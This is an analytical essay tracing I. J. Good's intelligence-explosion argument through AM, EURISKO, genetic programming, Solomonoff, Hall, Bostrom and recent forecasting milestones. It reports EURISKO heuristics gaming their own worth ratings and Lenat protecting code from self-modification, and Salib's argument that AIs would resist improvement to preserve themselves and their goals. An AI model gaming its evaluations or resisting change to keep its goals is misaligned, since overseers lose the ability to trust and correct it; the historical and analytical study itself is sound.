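In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord says that the repetition in step 5 is only implicit in the famous passage. Good came closer to stating it in his introduction, where he wrote that "later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines".

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 if "design" means the work of one designer. Each remaining step depends on a premise that Good did not state.

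Step 4 depends on the assumption that a machine that can outdo any single designer can also outdo a community of designers. It needs this assumption because a large community built the first machine, using computers, laboratories, factories and the written work of earlier engineers. A machine that outdoes the best member of that community might not be able to repeat the community's work, let alone improve on it.

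A partial reply is that the machine can start with its own design and change one part, just as one programmer can improve a program that hundreds of people wrote. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore quite plausibly make some improvement to itself. Whether it could make a large one, or make improvements faster than the community already was, still depends on how its capacity compares with the community's.

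**Each improvement makes the next one no harder to get.** Yudkowsky quotes a version of this premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the "proportionality thesis". It says that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each increase is only half the last, every machine may be more intelligent than its designer, but the total levels off and there is no explosion.

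The gains must also include a better ability to design machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve from changes that only make it better at its tasks. A successor that writes better poetry but is no better at designing machines would not continue the process.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) argues that a chain of single machines, each designing the next, must end. It measures an agent's intelligence by its mathematical knowledge and ranks agents with ordinals, numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond infinity. If a machine knows its successor's code and knows that the successor's mathematical knowledge is true, the successor ranks below it on this measure. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a chain of such machines must eventually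 stop.

This shows less than it seems to, because designers rarely know their creations so well. Engineers who train a neural network to play chess have its code but cannot prove that its judgements are correct, and it may still beat all of them. The paper itself describes a way around this limit, in which two machines each write part of a successor's code and keep it secret from the other, so that neither knows the whole. Designers who collaborate this way might be able to keep producing successors beyond the point where a single line of designers would have to stop.

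**Design may not be the main limit on progress.** Step 6 requires the new designs to become working machines quickly. Vinding doubts that human engineers are the main bottleneck in building better machines. Even if they are, he argues, a millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy. In the processor example, making and testing chips took a year, which was a small part of the original project but most of the shortened one.

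The argument also doesn't show that a machine able to design a better one would do so. Good touched on this with the story of the machine that refused. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) takes the refusal more seriously in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that improved AIs would threaten their unimproved originals in the same way that smarter-than-human AIs would threaten people, so most machines able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

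Good's answer is that the machine could improve itself gradually, but this helps only if the machine still regards the changed version as itself. A machine that wanted to keep its goals might avoid changing "out of all recognition."

### Whether any reading is sufficient

The individual reading needs all three premises. The collective reading doesn't need the first, because the machines already match the community. But machines that exactly equal all human inventors only double research input, so if nothing else changes, they can at most double the pace of invention, a one-off gain. For progress to keep accelerating, the machines would have to multiply or improve, and the other two premises would have to hold.

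A machine that satisfies the design-only reading can outdesign the teams that built it, so this reading does not need the first premise either. But each advance could still be harder than the last, or progress could be delayed until a factory was available to build the machine's designs. Ultraintelligence is therefore not sufficient for an explosion on any of the three readings.

### Whether ultraintelligence is necessary

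An intelligence explosion might also start without a machine that matches all human inventive capacity. In his 1958 lecture, Good required only a machine that could design a better one. Vinding quotes Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who also expect the feedback to begin once an AI has "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". They do not require it to excel at anything else. The machine could also delegate the work. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrow goals, such as research.

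Good gave one reason to doubt that a machine could excel at design alone. He thought it "very possible" that natural language, or something like it, was an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. If so, a machine would have to be good at language, and perhaps at much else, to become a great designer, though it would still not need to surpass everyone at everything.

Machines that only match people might also be enough to start a feedback loop. Ord discusses a model by Davidson and colleagues in which AI systems do research as well as a person, and their research makes them cheaper to run. The same computers can then run more of them, and the larger workforce finds ways to cut the cost further. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", because it can happen without any machine becoming more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the machines could also work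 on raising their intelligence.

Good did not consider this route. He expected engineers to get from ordinary ability to ultraintelligence for about double the cost. One argument for such a short step is that the brains of ordinary people and geniuses have nearly the same design, so a machine that matched one should soon match the other. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* answers that a dead person's brain can also closely resemble a living person's. AI became more capable than a dead brain years ago, but that did not mean it was about to surpass a living one. Small differences can stop a brain from working well, but we can learn little from this about how hard it is to build a better one.

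The loop might even begin with machines that are worse than people at many parts of research, if people do those parts. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* cautions that AI doing a growing share of research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. The improvements from one cycle must increase the capacity to make the next ones.

### What "last invention" means

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people "need ever make". His reason, given in the essay's conclusions, was that the machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. The claim therefore depends on the three premises as well as on the definition.

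Without an intelligence explosion, a machine that satisfies only the individual reading would leave people with plenty to invent. It might be better than any doctor at finding medicines and any engineer at designing bridges, but it could do only a limited amount of work each day. If it did the work of ten excellent inventors, a society that dismissed its human inventors would lose nearly all its inventive capacity.

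On the collective reading, people could stop inventing once the machines equalled all of them together, and new inventions would arrive at the old rate. If people carried on, progress would be at most twice as fast. Human work would become unimportant only when the machines were far ahead of the whole community.

On the design-only reading, people would no longer need to design computers, but they would still have to invent vaccines and better crops. The machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it, or one of its successors, could design other machines to do this work.

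## 1976 to 2010: programs that invented and then stalled

About ten years after Good's essay, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built a program called AM that devised new mathematical concepts. His next program, EURISKO, could also revise its own methods of discovery. John Koza, also at Stanford, later used simulated evolution to design electrical circuits that matched patented ones. People counted some of the results as inventions, but none of these programs started a self-reinforcing loop of improvement.

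### AM and the prime numbers

*AM*, Lenat's doctoral thesis (1976), describes a program that started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and no knowledge of numbers. The program stored each concept as a record with 25 slots for information such as its definition, examples and worth. The definition was a short piece of LISP code that tested whether something was an example of the concept. Most of the other slots were empty.

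AM filled them with the help of about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, in a repeating cycle:

1. The program kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. Each task came with reasons for doing it, and these determined its priority.
2. It took the task at the top of the list and looked up the heuristics stored with that concept and with more general ones.
3. It ran those heuristics within a time limit. They could fill a slot, create a new concept or add tasks to the list.

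AM tested random pairs of objects to see if they were equal sets, and very few were. One heuristic was to loosen any concept that had few examples, so AM loosened "equal" to "has the same length as", which gave it a basis for numbers. Addition and multiplication followed, and a heuristic for reversing interesting operations led it from multiplication to finding a number's divisors.

*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) reproduces part of a run. A heuristic for examining extreme cases led AM to group numbers by how many divisors they had. It found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. All the numbers with three divisors were squares, and their square roots had exactly two divisors. AM raised its interest rating for both groups, and the person watching typed in the usual name for numbers with two divisors, "Primes".

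Within a couple of hours AM had defined about 300 new concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but had no means of proving it. In the thesis, Lenat wrote that AM had found no new mathematics purely on its own, though in his 1979 account he credited it with a new result about numbers with very many divisors.

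The journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. The program was defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat had written its heuristics for sets, and they worked poorly on number theory. He added some new ones by hand, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

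Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who rebuilt parts of both programs, found a more specific fault. AM's step from sets to numbers depended on one heuristic, which replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T. Any list of five things became five Ts, and Lenat named the resulting class "Numbers". But the heuristic worked only once, because it could only recognise patterns that came from simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting items, and could do nothing more with the concept it had produced. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) concludes that a discovery program halts when it cannot use its new concepts to build further ones.

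Good implicitly assumed that each improvement would make the next one no harder to get. That assumption failed for AM, whose best discovery took it into a field where its methods hardly worked.

### EURISKO and rules that change rules

Lenat's remedy was to let the program discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. In AM, a heuristic was a lump of LISP code. The new program, EURISKO, stored each heuristic as a record, just like a mathematical concept, with slots for the conditions for using it, the actions it took and its past performance (Lenat, 1983). One heuristic could therefore take another as input and produce a changed version.

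In one run, a heuristic that Lenat labels H12 had succeeded many times. A second heuristic was to generalise anything with a record like that. H12 applied only when several conditions held together, and a third heuristic replaced the "and" between them with "or". The altered version triggered much more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. It tested them, recorded how they performed and made two permanent.

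This is a small example of what Good had called learning "of type II", in which a system improves the way it improves. Lenat reported that EURISKO began one set of mathematical runs with about 200 concepts. In about 500 hours it considered another thousand and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to the mathematics. Lenat did not report how much the 11 heuristics sped up later discovery, which one would need to know to estimate the gain from each round of improvement.

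EURISKO could also alter parts of its own code. LISP has a fast test for whether two things are the same stored object and a slower one for whether their contents match. EURISKO tried swapping one for the other throughout its code. This occasionally improved the program, but substituting the faster test usually introduced bugs. Lenat also let EURISKO change its main control cycle, and every change it made there caused bugs.

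Judging improvements was another problem, as Good had expected. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat investigated and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Another heuristic was a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics, and it was among the first to be deleted. Since heuristics could change any of the code, including any safeguard Lenat wrote, he finally put a small part of the program beyond their reach.

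### The trillion-credit fleet

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, whose players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten options each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ possible designs, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them, compared winners with losers and turned the differences into design rules. It ran about 10,000 battles over 1,300 hours of computing, or about eight minutes each.

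Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 50 ships in the first four exchanges of fire, while the enemy lost 19 of its 20. EURISKO won the American championship with this fleet in 1981, and with a different one in 1982 under changed rules. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

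Many of the winning ideas exploited flaws in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to a real navy.

He also contributed a great deal by hand. He entered 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting fleet. After each night's run, he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited himself with 60 percent of the win and the program with 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

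The second victory came closer to a feedback loop than the first, because earlier discoveries sped up later ones. The organisers published the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, which Lenat told Johnson would have been too little time in the first year. But EURISKO already had general heuristics from 1981, such as choosing designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, and these helped it find a new fleet quickly. The benefit was confined to one game, however, and a winning fleet does not improve the program that designed it.

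### Circuits

Better computer chips would have made EURISKO run faster, so its work on circuit design bears more directly on Good's argument. Lenat set it to design chips with several stacked layers of components. At first the program simulated electric charges moving through materials, and it soon rebuilt standard parts such as the transistor. James Gibbons, the Stanford professor who advised the project, thought the simulation was too detailed. The team switched to describing only the paths that current could follow, and left Gibbons to work out how to build any interesting designs.

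The program soon designed a compact device that carried out two logical operations at once, and Lenat's team made it the basic component of their layered designs. About one in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took about ten times as much computing as designing the Traveller fleets. A less practical EURISKO design, reported by Johnson, was a memory cell that would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist.

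For these designs to speed up EURISKO, somebody would have had to manufacture the chips, build a computer from them and run the program on it. That would have taken years, and the program would still have had the same weaknesses.

### Why the programs seemed to work

Lenat first thought that AM had stalled because it couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it discovered. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) explain that this was much harder to fix than they had expected, and that trying to fix it showed them why AM had succeeded. They came to believe that how a program stores its ideas is crucial.

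Lenat had set out much of this diagnosis the year before. AM was making small changes to short pieces of LISP code, though it seemed to be exploring mathematics. LISP is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one concept often produced the code for another useful concept. For example, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets and get the definition of a list of lists. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look more like a fluke.

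The method works only while definitions are short. Suppose each line could be written in ten plausible ways. A two-line definition then has 100 variants, which a program can easily search, but a 30-line definition has 10³⁰, nearly all of them useless. AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built new concepts out of old ones.

The heuristics had been too long from the start, and some had over a page of code in a single slot. When Lenat's team first applied heuristics to one another, the results were terrible. The team then split the code among many more kinds of slot, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to produce useful heuristics. This supports the diagnosis, since the same kinds of small change that had failed on long pieces of code worked on short ones.

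Much of the programs' inventive capacity came from the people who designed their representations. EURISKO could sometimes add a new kind of slot on its own. When the list of a chip's parts grew too long, for instance, it made separate slots for gates, wires and other components. But Lenat's team had taken about six years to find a representation in which this could work at all.

The evidence for the diagnosis is still limited. Lenat admitted that his argument was partly circular, because he used his conditions for successful discovery to explain the same programs he had drawn them from. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. That seems harsh on Lenat, whom Haase credits with the unusual step of investigating his own program's problems, but few other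 researchers tested his explanation.

### Breeding designs

Genetic programming, which Koza developed from the late 1980s, needs far fewer hand-written rules about how to discover things. To design a circuit, a user first specifies what it should do and which components it may contain. The program then works in generations:

1. It creates a large population of random designs.
2. It simulates each design and scores how well it does the job.
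3. It selects designs for breeding, favouring those with high scores.
4. It swaps parts between pairs of selected designs and makes occasional random changes.
5. It scores the new designs and repeats the process until one is good enough or time runs out.

Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met at least one of eight criteria, which apply to the result regardless of how it was produced. For example, a design could qualify if it matched or improved on a patented invention, or if it deserved publication as a new scientific result. A program could qualify by being competitive with human contestants in a regulated contest. One list from the early 2000s has 36 such results. Karthik Kannappan and colleagues cite a survey that found 28 cases in which genetic programming had duplicated the function of a patented invention, infringed a patent or created a patentable new invention.

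The circuits that Koza's group re-created included a filter for separating electrical signals by frequency, which George Campbell of the American telephone company AT&T had patented in 1917. Re-creating a patented design without being given it is good evidence that a program is inventive, but weaker evidence that it could extend the state of the art, because an old patent shows that the problem has a solution of manageable size.

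Scoring takes most of the computing time. A population of 100,000 designs run for 100 generations requires 10 million simulations. At one second each, these take about 116 days on one processor, or just under three hours on 1,000. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) found that results had become more intricate broadly in line with the growth in available computing power, and he predicted that this growth would bring more such results.

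That pattern suggests the progress came from outside the programs. Chip manufacturers made computers faster every year, and genetic programming produced better designs as a result, but those designs did not make the computers faster. People also chose each problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the program could not move on to a new problem after solving one. A loop could still have formed if the results had improved the search itself, but a better filter does not help a program design the next filter. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used the same cycle of variation and scoring, with language models writing the changes.

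### The bootstrap fallacy

By the 2000s, many researchers had concluded from such failures that no machine could improve itself without limit. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall reports in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that they called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy". He names AM, EURISKO and genetic programming among the evidence, since each could handle only limited complexity.

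One argument for the dictum is more general. A system that learns quickly must favour some kinds of answer over others, because it can't try everything. The stronger this bias, the faster the system learns, but the more likely it is to get stuck where the bias no longer fits. AM's preference for small changes to short LISP code was one such bias. If every usable learner has one, every learner may eventually stall. Hall replies that a community can try many biases, even if each member is stuck with one.

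Hall agrees that many machines have stalled, but he denies that this proves all possible machines must. Biological evolution also searches for new structures by varying old ones, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it went on to produce animals and people, there must be some way to keep a search manageable as its products become more complex. Hall thinks programmers could probably adapt that method to software once they understood it. His main reason for optimism is that science as a whole seems to have no limit to what it can learn.

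Evolution shows that a search can avoid stalling, but not that it can do so quickly, since evolution took billions of years. Hall suggests that unlimited improvement needs a community of machines, each as able as a research scientist. AM and EURISKO were far below that level, so neither their successes nor their failures are evidence for or against his view.

When AM stalled, Lenat worked out why and designed a different way of storing its ideas. None of these programs could diagnose its own failure and redesign itself, so their failures are weak evidence about a machine that could do both.

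## 1985 to 2025: from beating one person to equalling all inventors

While Lenat was still trying to get EURISKO to find good heuristics for itself, the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out what might happen once machines matched human researchers. Good had compared his ultraintelligent machine with one person at a time, so he had to assume, without saying so, that a machine able to outdo any single designer could also outdo a community of designers. Solomonoff did not need this assumption because he compared machines with the whole community of computer scientists, but he still had to explain how to get from one capable machine to the equal of a community. He proposed copying the machine, a solution many later writers adopted.

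### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed seven milestones and guessed how long each would take.

| Milestone | Achievement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that began modern AI research | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative work | 1 to 50 years after 1985, most likely 2 to 25 |
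| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine close to human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the computer science community | About 10 years after E |
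| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Added together, these intervals put Milestone G between about 2015 and 2070. Nearly all of that range comes from Milestone B, which Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck. Too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply many facts about one narrow field) was drawing graduate students away from it.

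The step from Milestone E to F needs no new idea. Solomonoff thought at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, so 10,000 copies of the Milestone E machine should come close to matching them. Training the first machine would be expensive, but engineers could copy its memory to the next one at little cost.

The copies would still need hardware. Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of one human brain would have cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them would have cost $100 billion. He assumed that the price of computing halved every four years, so ten halvings by 2025 would cut it about a thousandfold. The 10,000 machines would then cost about $100 million, or $10,000 each.

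### The infinity point

Solomonoff then asked what would happen if somebody kept buying machines and the machines helped to make computing cheaper. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It starts at 1, the size of the human community. The computing power a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *t* is time in years. *R* is yearly spending on machines, scaled so that at starting prices *R* = 1 buys machines equivalent to the whole human community in a year.

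The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the year's spending will buy. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would halve the price every four years. Combining the equations gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once the community is large, the squared term dominates. Doubling the community then makes it grow four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so *c* reaches infinity on a definite date.

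Suppose a whole community initially costs $100 million and a sponsor spends $10 million a year. The sponsor can buy 1,000 machines in the first year, so *R* is 0.1.

| Years from start | Size of community | Time to halve the price at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | Infinite | None |

Solomonoff gave the time to infinity as 11.11 years, slightly longer than the exact solution of his equation. Cutting spending a hundredfold, from $100 million to $1 million a year, lengthens the time less than fivefold, from 4.6 to 21.5 years. The effect is limited because human computer scientists keep making the machines cheaper, even if the sponsor buys very few at first.

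The infinity comes from the second equation, in which improvements get no harder, so each halving of the price takes as much research as the last. If the starting pace were the same but each halving took twice as much research as the last, the infinity would disappear. The community would be about 3.8 times its original size after 11 years and would settle into doubling every 5.3 years. If each halving took only one and a half times as much research as the last, growth would still become infinite, but later.

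Solomonoff knew that an infinity in an equation usually means the equation no longer describes reality. Past progress had depended on replacing vacuum tubes with transistors, and then transistors with integrated circuits. He could see new technologies that might keep prices falling for a while, but beyond those he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

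Even that claim depends on the least believable part of the curve. The community reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point. For it to grow from 10 times its original size to 100 times, computing has to become 100 times cheaper in about a year. The equations assume that every improvement reaches the next machine immediately, but improvements in chips have to be designed, tested and manufactured, which can take years.

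Solomonoff came to doubt two of his estimates after he could no longer change the paper. He might have underestimated hardware costs by a factor of 3 to 10, which would set his timeline back by about 6 to 13 years at the rate of price decline he assumed. But he might also have overestimated, by at least as large a factor, the size of machine needed to match the community. Scientists can share their ideas only through slow channels such as speech, while the parts of one large machine could communicate quickly and in full detail. Making a machine ten times as large might therefore make it much more than ten times as productive.

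Later writers, including Ord, often turn his argument into one about machines that keep doubling their own speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes one such version, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In the 1985 equations, the community grows instead, and it needs continued funding. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a true infinity, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that progress could still transform the world before reaching them.

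### Hall's scientific community

Hall's case for unlimited machine improvement also depends on turning one machine into many. Individual people access long-term memory slowly, age, and die, but science as a whole does not have these limits. Hall concluded that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community.

Here, "human-level" has to mean the level of a research scientist. Hall put this at an IQ of about 140, or roughly the top 1 percent of people. He wondered whether a sped-up machine with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. If so, any number of machines with an IQ of 100 could still fall short. But Hall had no evidence for where the threshold lies, and he acknowledged that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate.

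Cost can delay Hall's community of 10,000 human-level AIs by decades, but doesn't rule it out as long as prices keep falling. In 2007 Hall estimated that only about the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and that each would roughly match one ordinary person. The community would need 10,000 such computers. Hall also expected machines of the same price to become 1,000 times as fast in ten years, which means doubling every year. At that rate, the price of the whole community would fall to the original price of one machine in about 13 years. With Solomonoff's four-year halving time, it would take 53 years.

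Hall used the expense to argue that an intelligence explosion would be slower than some writers feared. He also expected the first human-level machines to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, which proved a poor guess about the order in which machines would gain skills.

Poor coordination does not stop 10,000 machines from matching 10,000 people if the machines coordinate equally well, because both communities lose the same share of their effort. It matters more once the machines outnumber the people. If each doubling of staff multiplies output by only 1.7, a community 100 times as large produces about 34 times as much. Solomonoff imagined such a community delivering a century's worth of inventions, from relativity to large computers, in one year. With the 1.7 multiplier, it would take about three years.

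Large groups can also be slow to respond. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives the example of the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum from one of its shops, an employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but only because the company worked out its procedures over months or years. A community that matches humanity's total output might therefore still be slow to solve a new problem.

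One commenter on the post argued that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. The commenter counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose. This is weak evidence, because compilers of such lists may pick a similar number of highlights from every period. Another commenter pointed out that modern highlights depend on many more layers of smaller discoveries. If the first commenter were right, cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would hardly slow progress, which is hard to believe.

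The most serious difficulty for Hall's argument is that copies of a machine all have the same biases. He relied on a community being able to try many biases, so that somebody would eventually find one that suited the problem. If only one bias in 100 leads to the solution, a thousand scientists with independent biases will almost certainly include someone who has the right one. A thousand identical machines have a 1 percent chance of having it, and adding more machines does not help.

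Engineers could give the copies different training or experiences. Hall thought that people form some of their biases through experience, and machines might too. But copies would work together easily partly because they shared goals and memories, so making them more different might also make them harder to coordinate. Hall's community requires machines that differ enough to disagree usefully, and he did not explain how engineers could achieve that.

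### Bostrom's two baselines

By 2012 writers were comparing machines with both the individual and the community. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) used the smartest human as the standard, while Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as leading to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared machines with both one person and all of humanity. A system reaches his human baseline when it matches a typical adult who has the information and technology available in a developed country. Good left open whether the person could use a computer, and Bostrom's baseline allows it. A system reaches the civilization baseline when it matches the combined intellectual ability of present-day humanity.

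His third landmark, the crossover, is the point after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than people's. It depends on how much work people are putting into that system, so it need not coincide with either baseline. If 2,000 researchers are improving a system, it can pass the crossover by contributing more than they do, even though humanity as a whole can do far more.

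Bostrom related progress to effort with a formula:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ resistance to improvement

He called effort "optimization power" and resistance "recalcitrance". Suppose a laboratory's staff put in 100 units of effort, and the system adds effort equal to its ability, which is now 10. If resistance is 100, ability rises by (100 + 10) ÷ 100, or 1.1 points a month. The next table compares the results if resistance stays at 100 and if it rises in proportion to ability.

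| Ability | Total effort | Monthly gain, constant resistance | Monthly gain, rising resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 |

In both cases the system reaches the crossover at an ability of 100, when it does as much work as the staff. With constant resistance its progress is speeding up by then, but with rising resistance it has slowed to less than a fifth of its starting pace. A laboratory could make a system pass the crossover by sending its researchers home, which would slow progress further. Past the crossover the system does more of the work than the staff, but an intelligence explosion also requires effort to grow faster than resistance.

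The formula cannot show whether this will happen. Nobody can measure resistance directly, so researchers have to infer it from the effort they put in and the improvement they get out. Forecasters need separate evidence about how resistance will change.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

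A task that splits into independent parts suits a collective, while a long chain of dependent steps suits a fast system. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would be only slightly quicker than one. The organisers argued that a sufficiently fast system could do anything a comparable collective could, trying different approaches one after another to make up for lacking the group's diversity.

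Hall wrote that a machine thinking a thousand times faster than a person could complete a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But a month-long experiment would still take a month, which for the machine would be like a person waiting more than 80 years.

Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the other two, so all three had the same "indirect reach". A collective might invent faster hardware, for example, and a fast system might discover how to build a better mind. This assumes that the first system is capable of making the necessary inventions. A collective of ordinary minds will not produce a quality superintelligence if the design depends on an idea that none of them can have. Machines that equal humanity's total output therefore won't necessarily go on to surpass it in quality.

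### PASTA

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, shifted attention from how intelligent machines are to the work they can take over. He used the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for an AI system or collection of systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

PASTA does not require artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do nearly everything people can, such as writing good novels or giving comforting advice. It also doesn't require a single brilliant machine. Karnofsky expected different AIs to learn different jobs, such as writing papers, criticising designs or planning manufacturing processes. "Manager" AIs could divide up the work, and others could act as judges. Developers might first train some judges to recognise original papers from how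 later papers cited them. They could then use those judges to train others that would need only the paper and the literature before it.

He expected all this to come from companies developing AI systems for their own purposes and earning money from them, not from a single project. Eventually, he thought, some set of these systems would be able to do everything in research that had once required a person. An observer looking for one ultraintelligent machine might miss this, because no single system would have to surpass people at everything.

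Karnofsky thought PASTA could cause explosive progress even if it was no better than human scientists. People have ideas that create wealth and can support a larger population, but the number of human minds grows slowly. PASTA systems could find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, and the new ones could join the search. They might also edit themselves to become better researchers, but his argument does not depend on this.

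PASTA covers more of the inventive process than Solomonoff's computer scientists or Hall's scientists, because it includes every human activity needed for technological progress. On a strict reading, this includes carrying out experiments as well as designing them, so systems that wrote excellent instructions but needed people to follow them would not qualify.

Like Good's definition, Karnofsky's does not specify a price or a speed. But his loop works only if PASTA is cheap enough to copy many times and the copies find enough improvements to pay for more copies.

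### The AI Futures milestones

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, divides the path to superintelligence into five main milestones, most of which specify how much computing power the machines may use.

- **Automated coder.** It can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project and match what they would achieve without AI. It may use 5 percent of the project's computing power.
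- **Superhuman AI researcher.** It can also replace the researchers. Its "research taste", or skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, is as good as if every researcher were as skilled as the best one. It may use 1 percent of the project's computing power for this work.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher.** Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
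- **Top-human-expert-dominating AI.** It is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
- **Artificial superintelligence.** Its lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

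The limits on computing power address a gap in Good's definition, which set no limit on the machine's cost. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a plainer test for an automated coder, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

These thresholds can be much lower than they sound. An automated coder only has to match a project's existing coding staff, say 100 people. The group's earlier "superhuman coder" had to match the same project if every coder were as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies, which on a simple count is the output of 90,000 of the best coders. If the 100 people keep working beside an automated coder, the project gains roughly a second coding staff. To gain more, the project must run more copies or improve the machine.

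The definition of a superintelligent AI researcher is harder to interpret. AI Futures Project measures its lead in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's abilities vary, and assumes that ability follows a bell curve. If the best researcher in a laboratory is one in 1,000, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. The machine would have to be three times as far above the median, at 9.3 standard deviations, a level that only about one person in 10²⁰ would reach. Only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so nobody can check whether the curve holds that far out, or what a researcher at that level could invent.

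Even the lower thresholds are difficult to test. The group originally forecast when automated coders would arrive using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete with a given reliability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. A model that can complete long tasks alone may still be unable to replace a staff who divide up work and maintain shared code.

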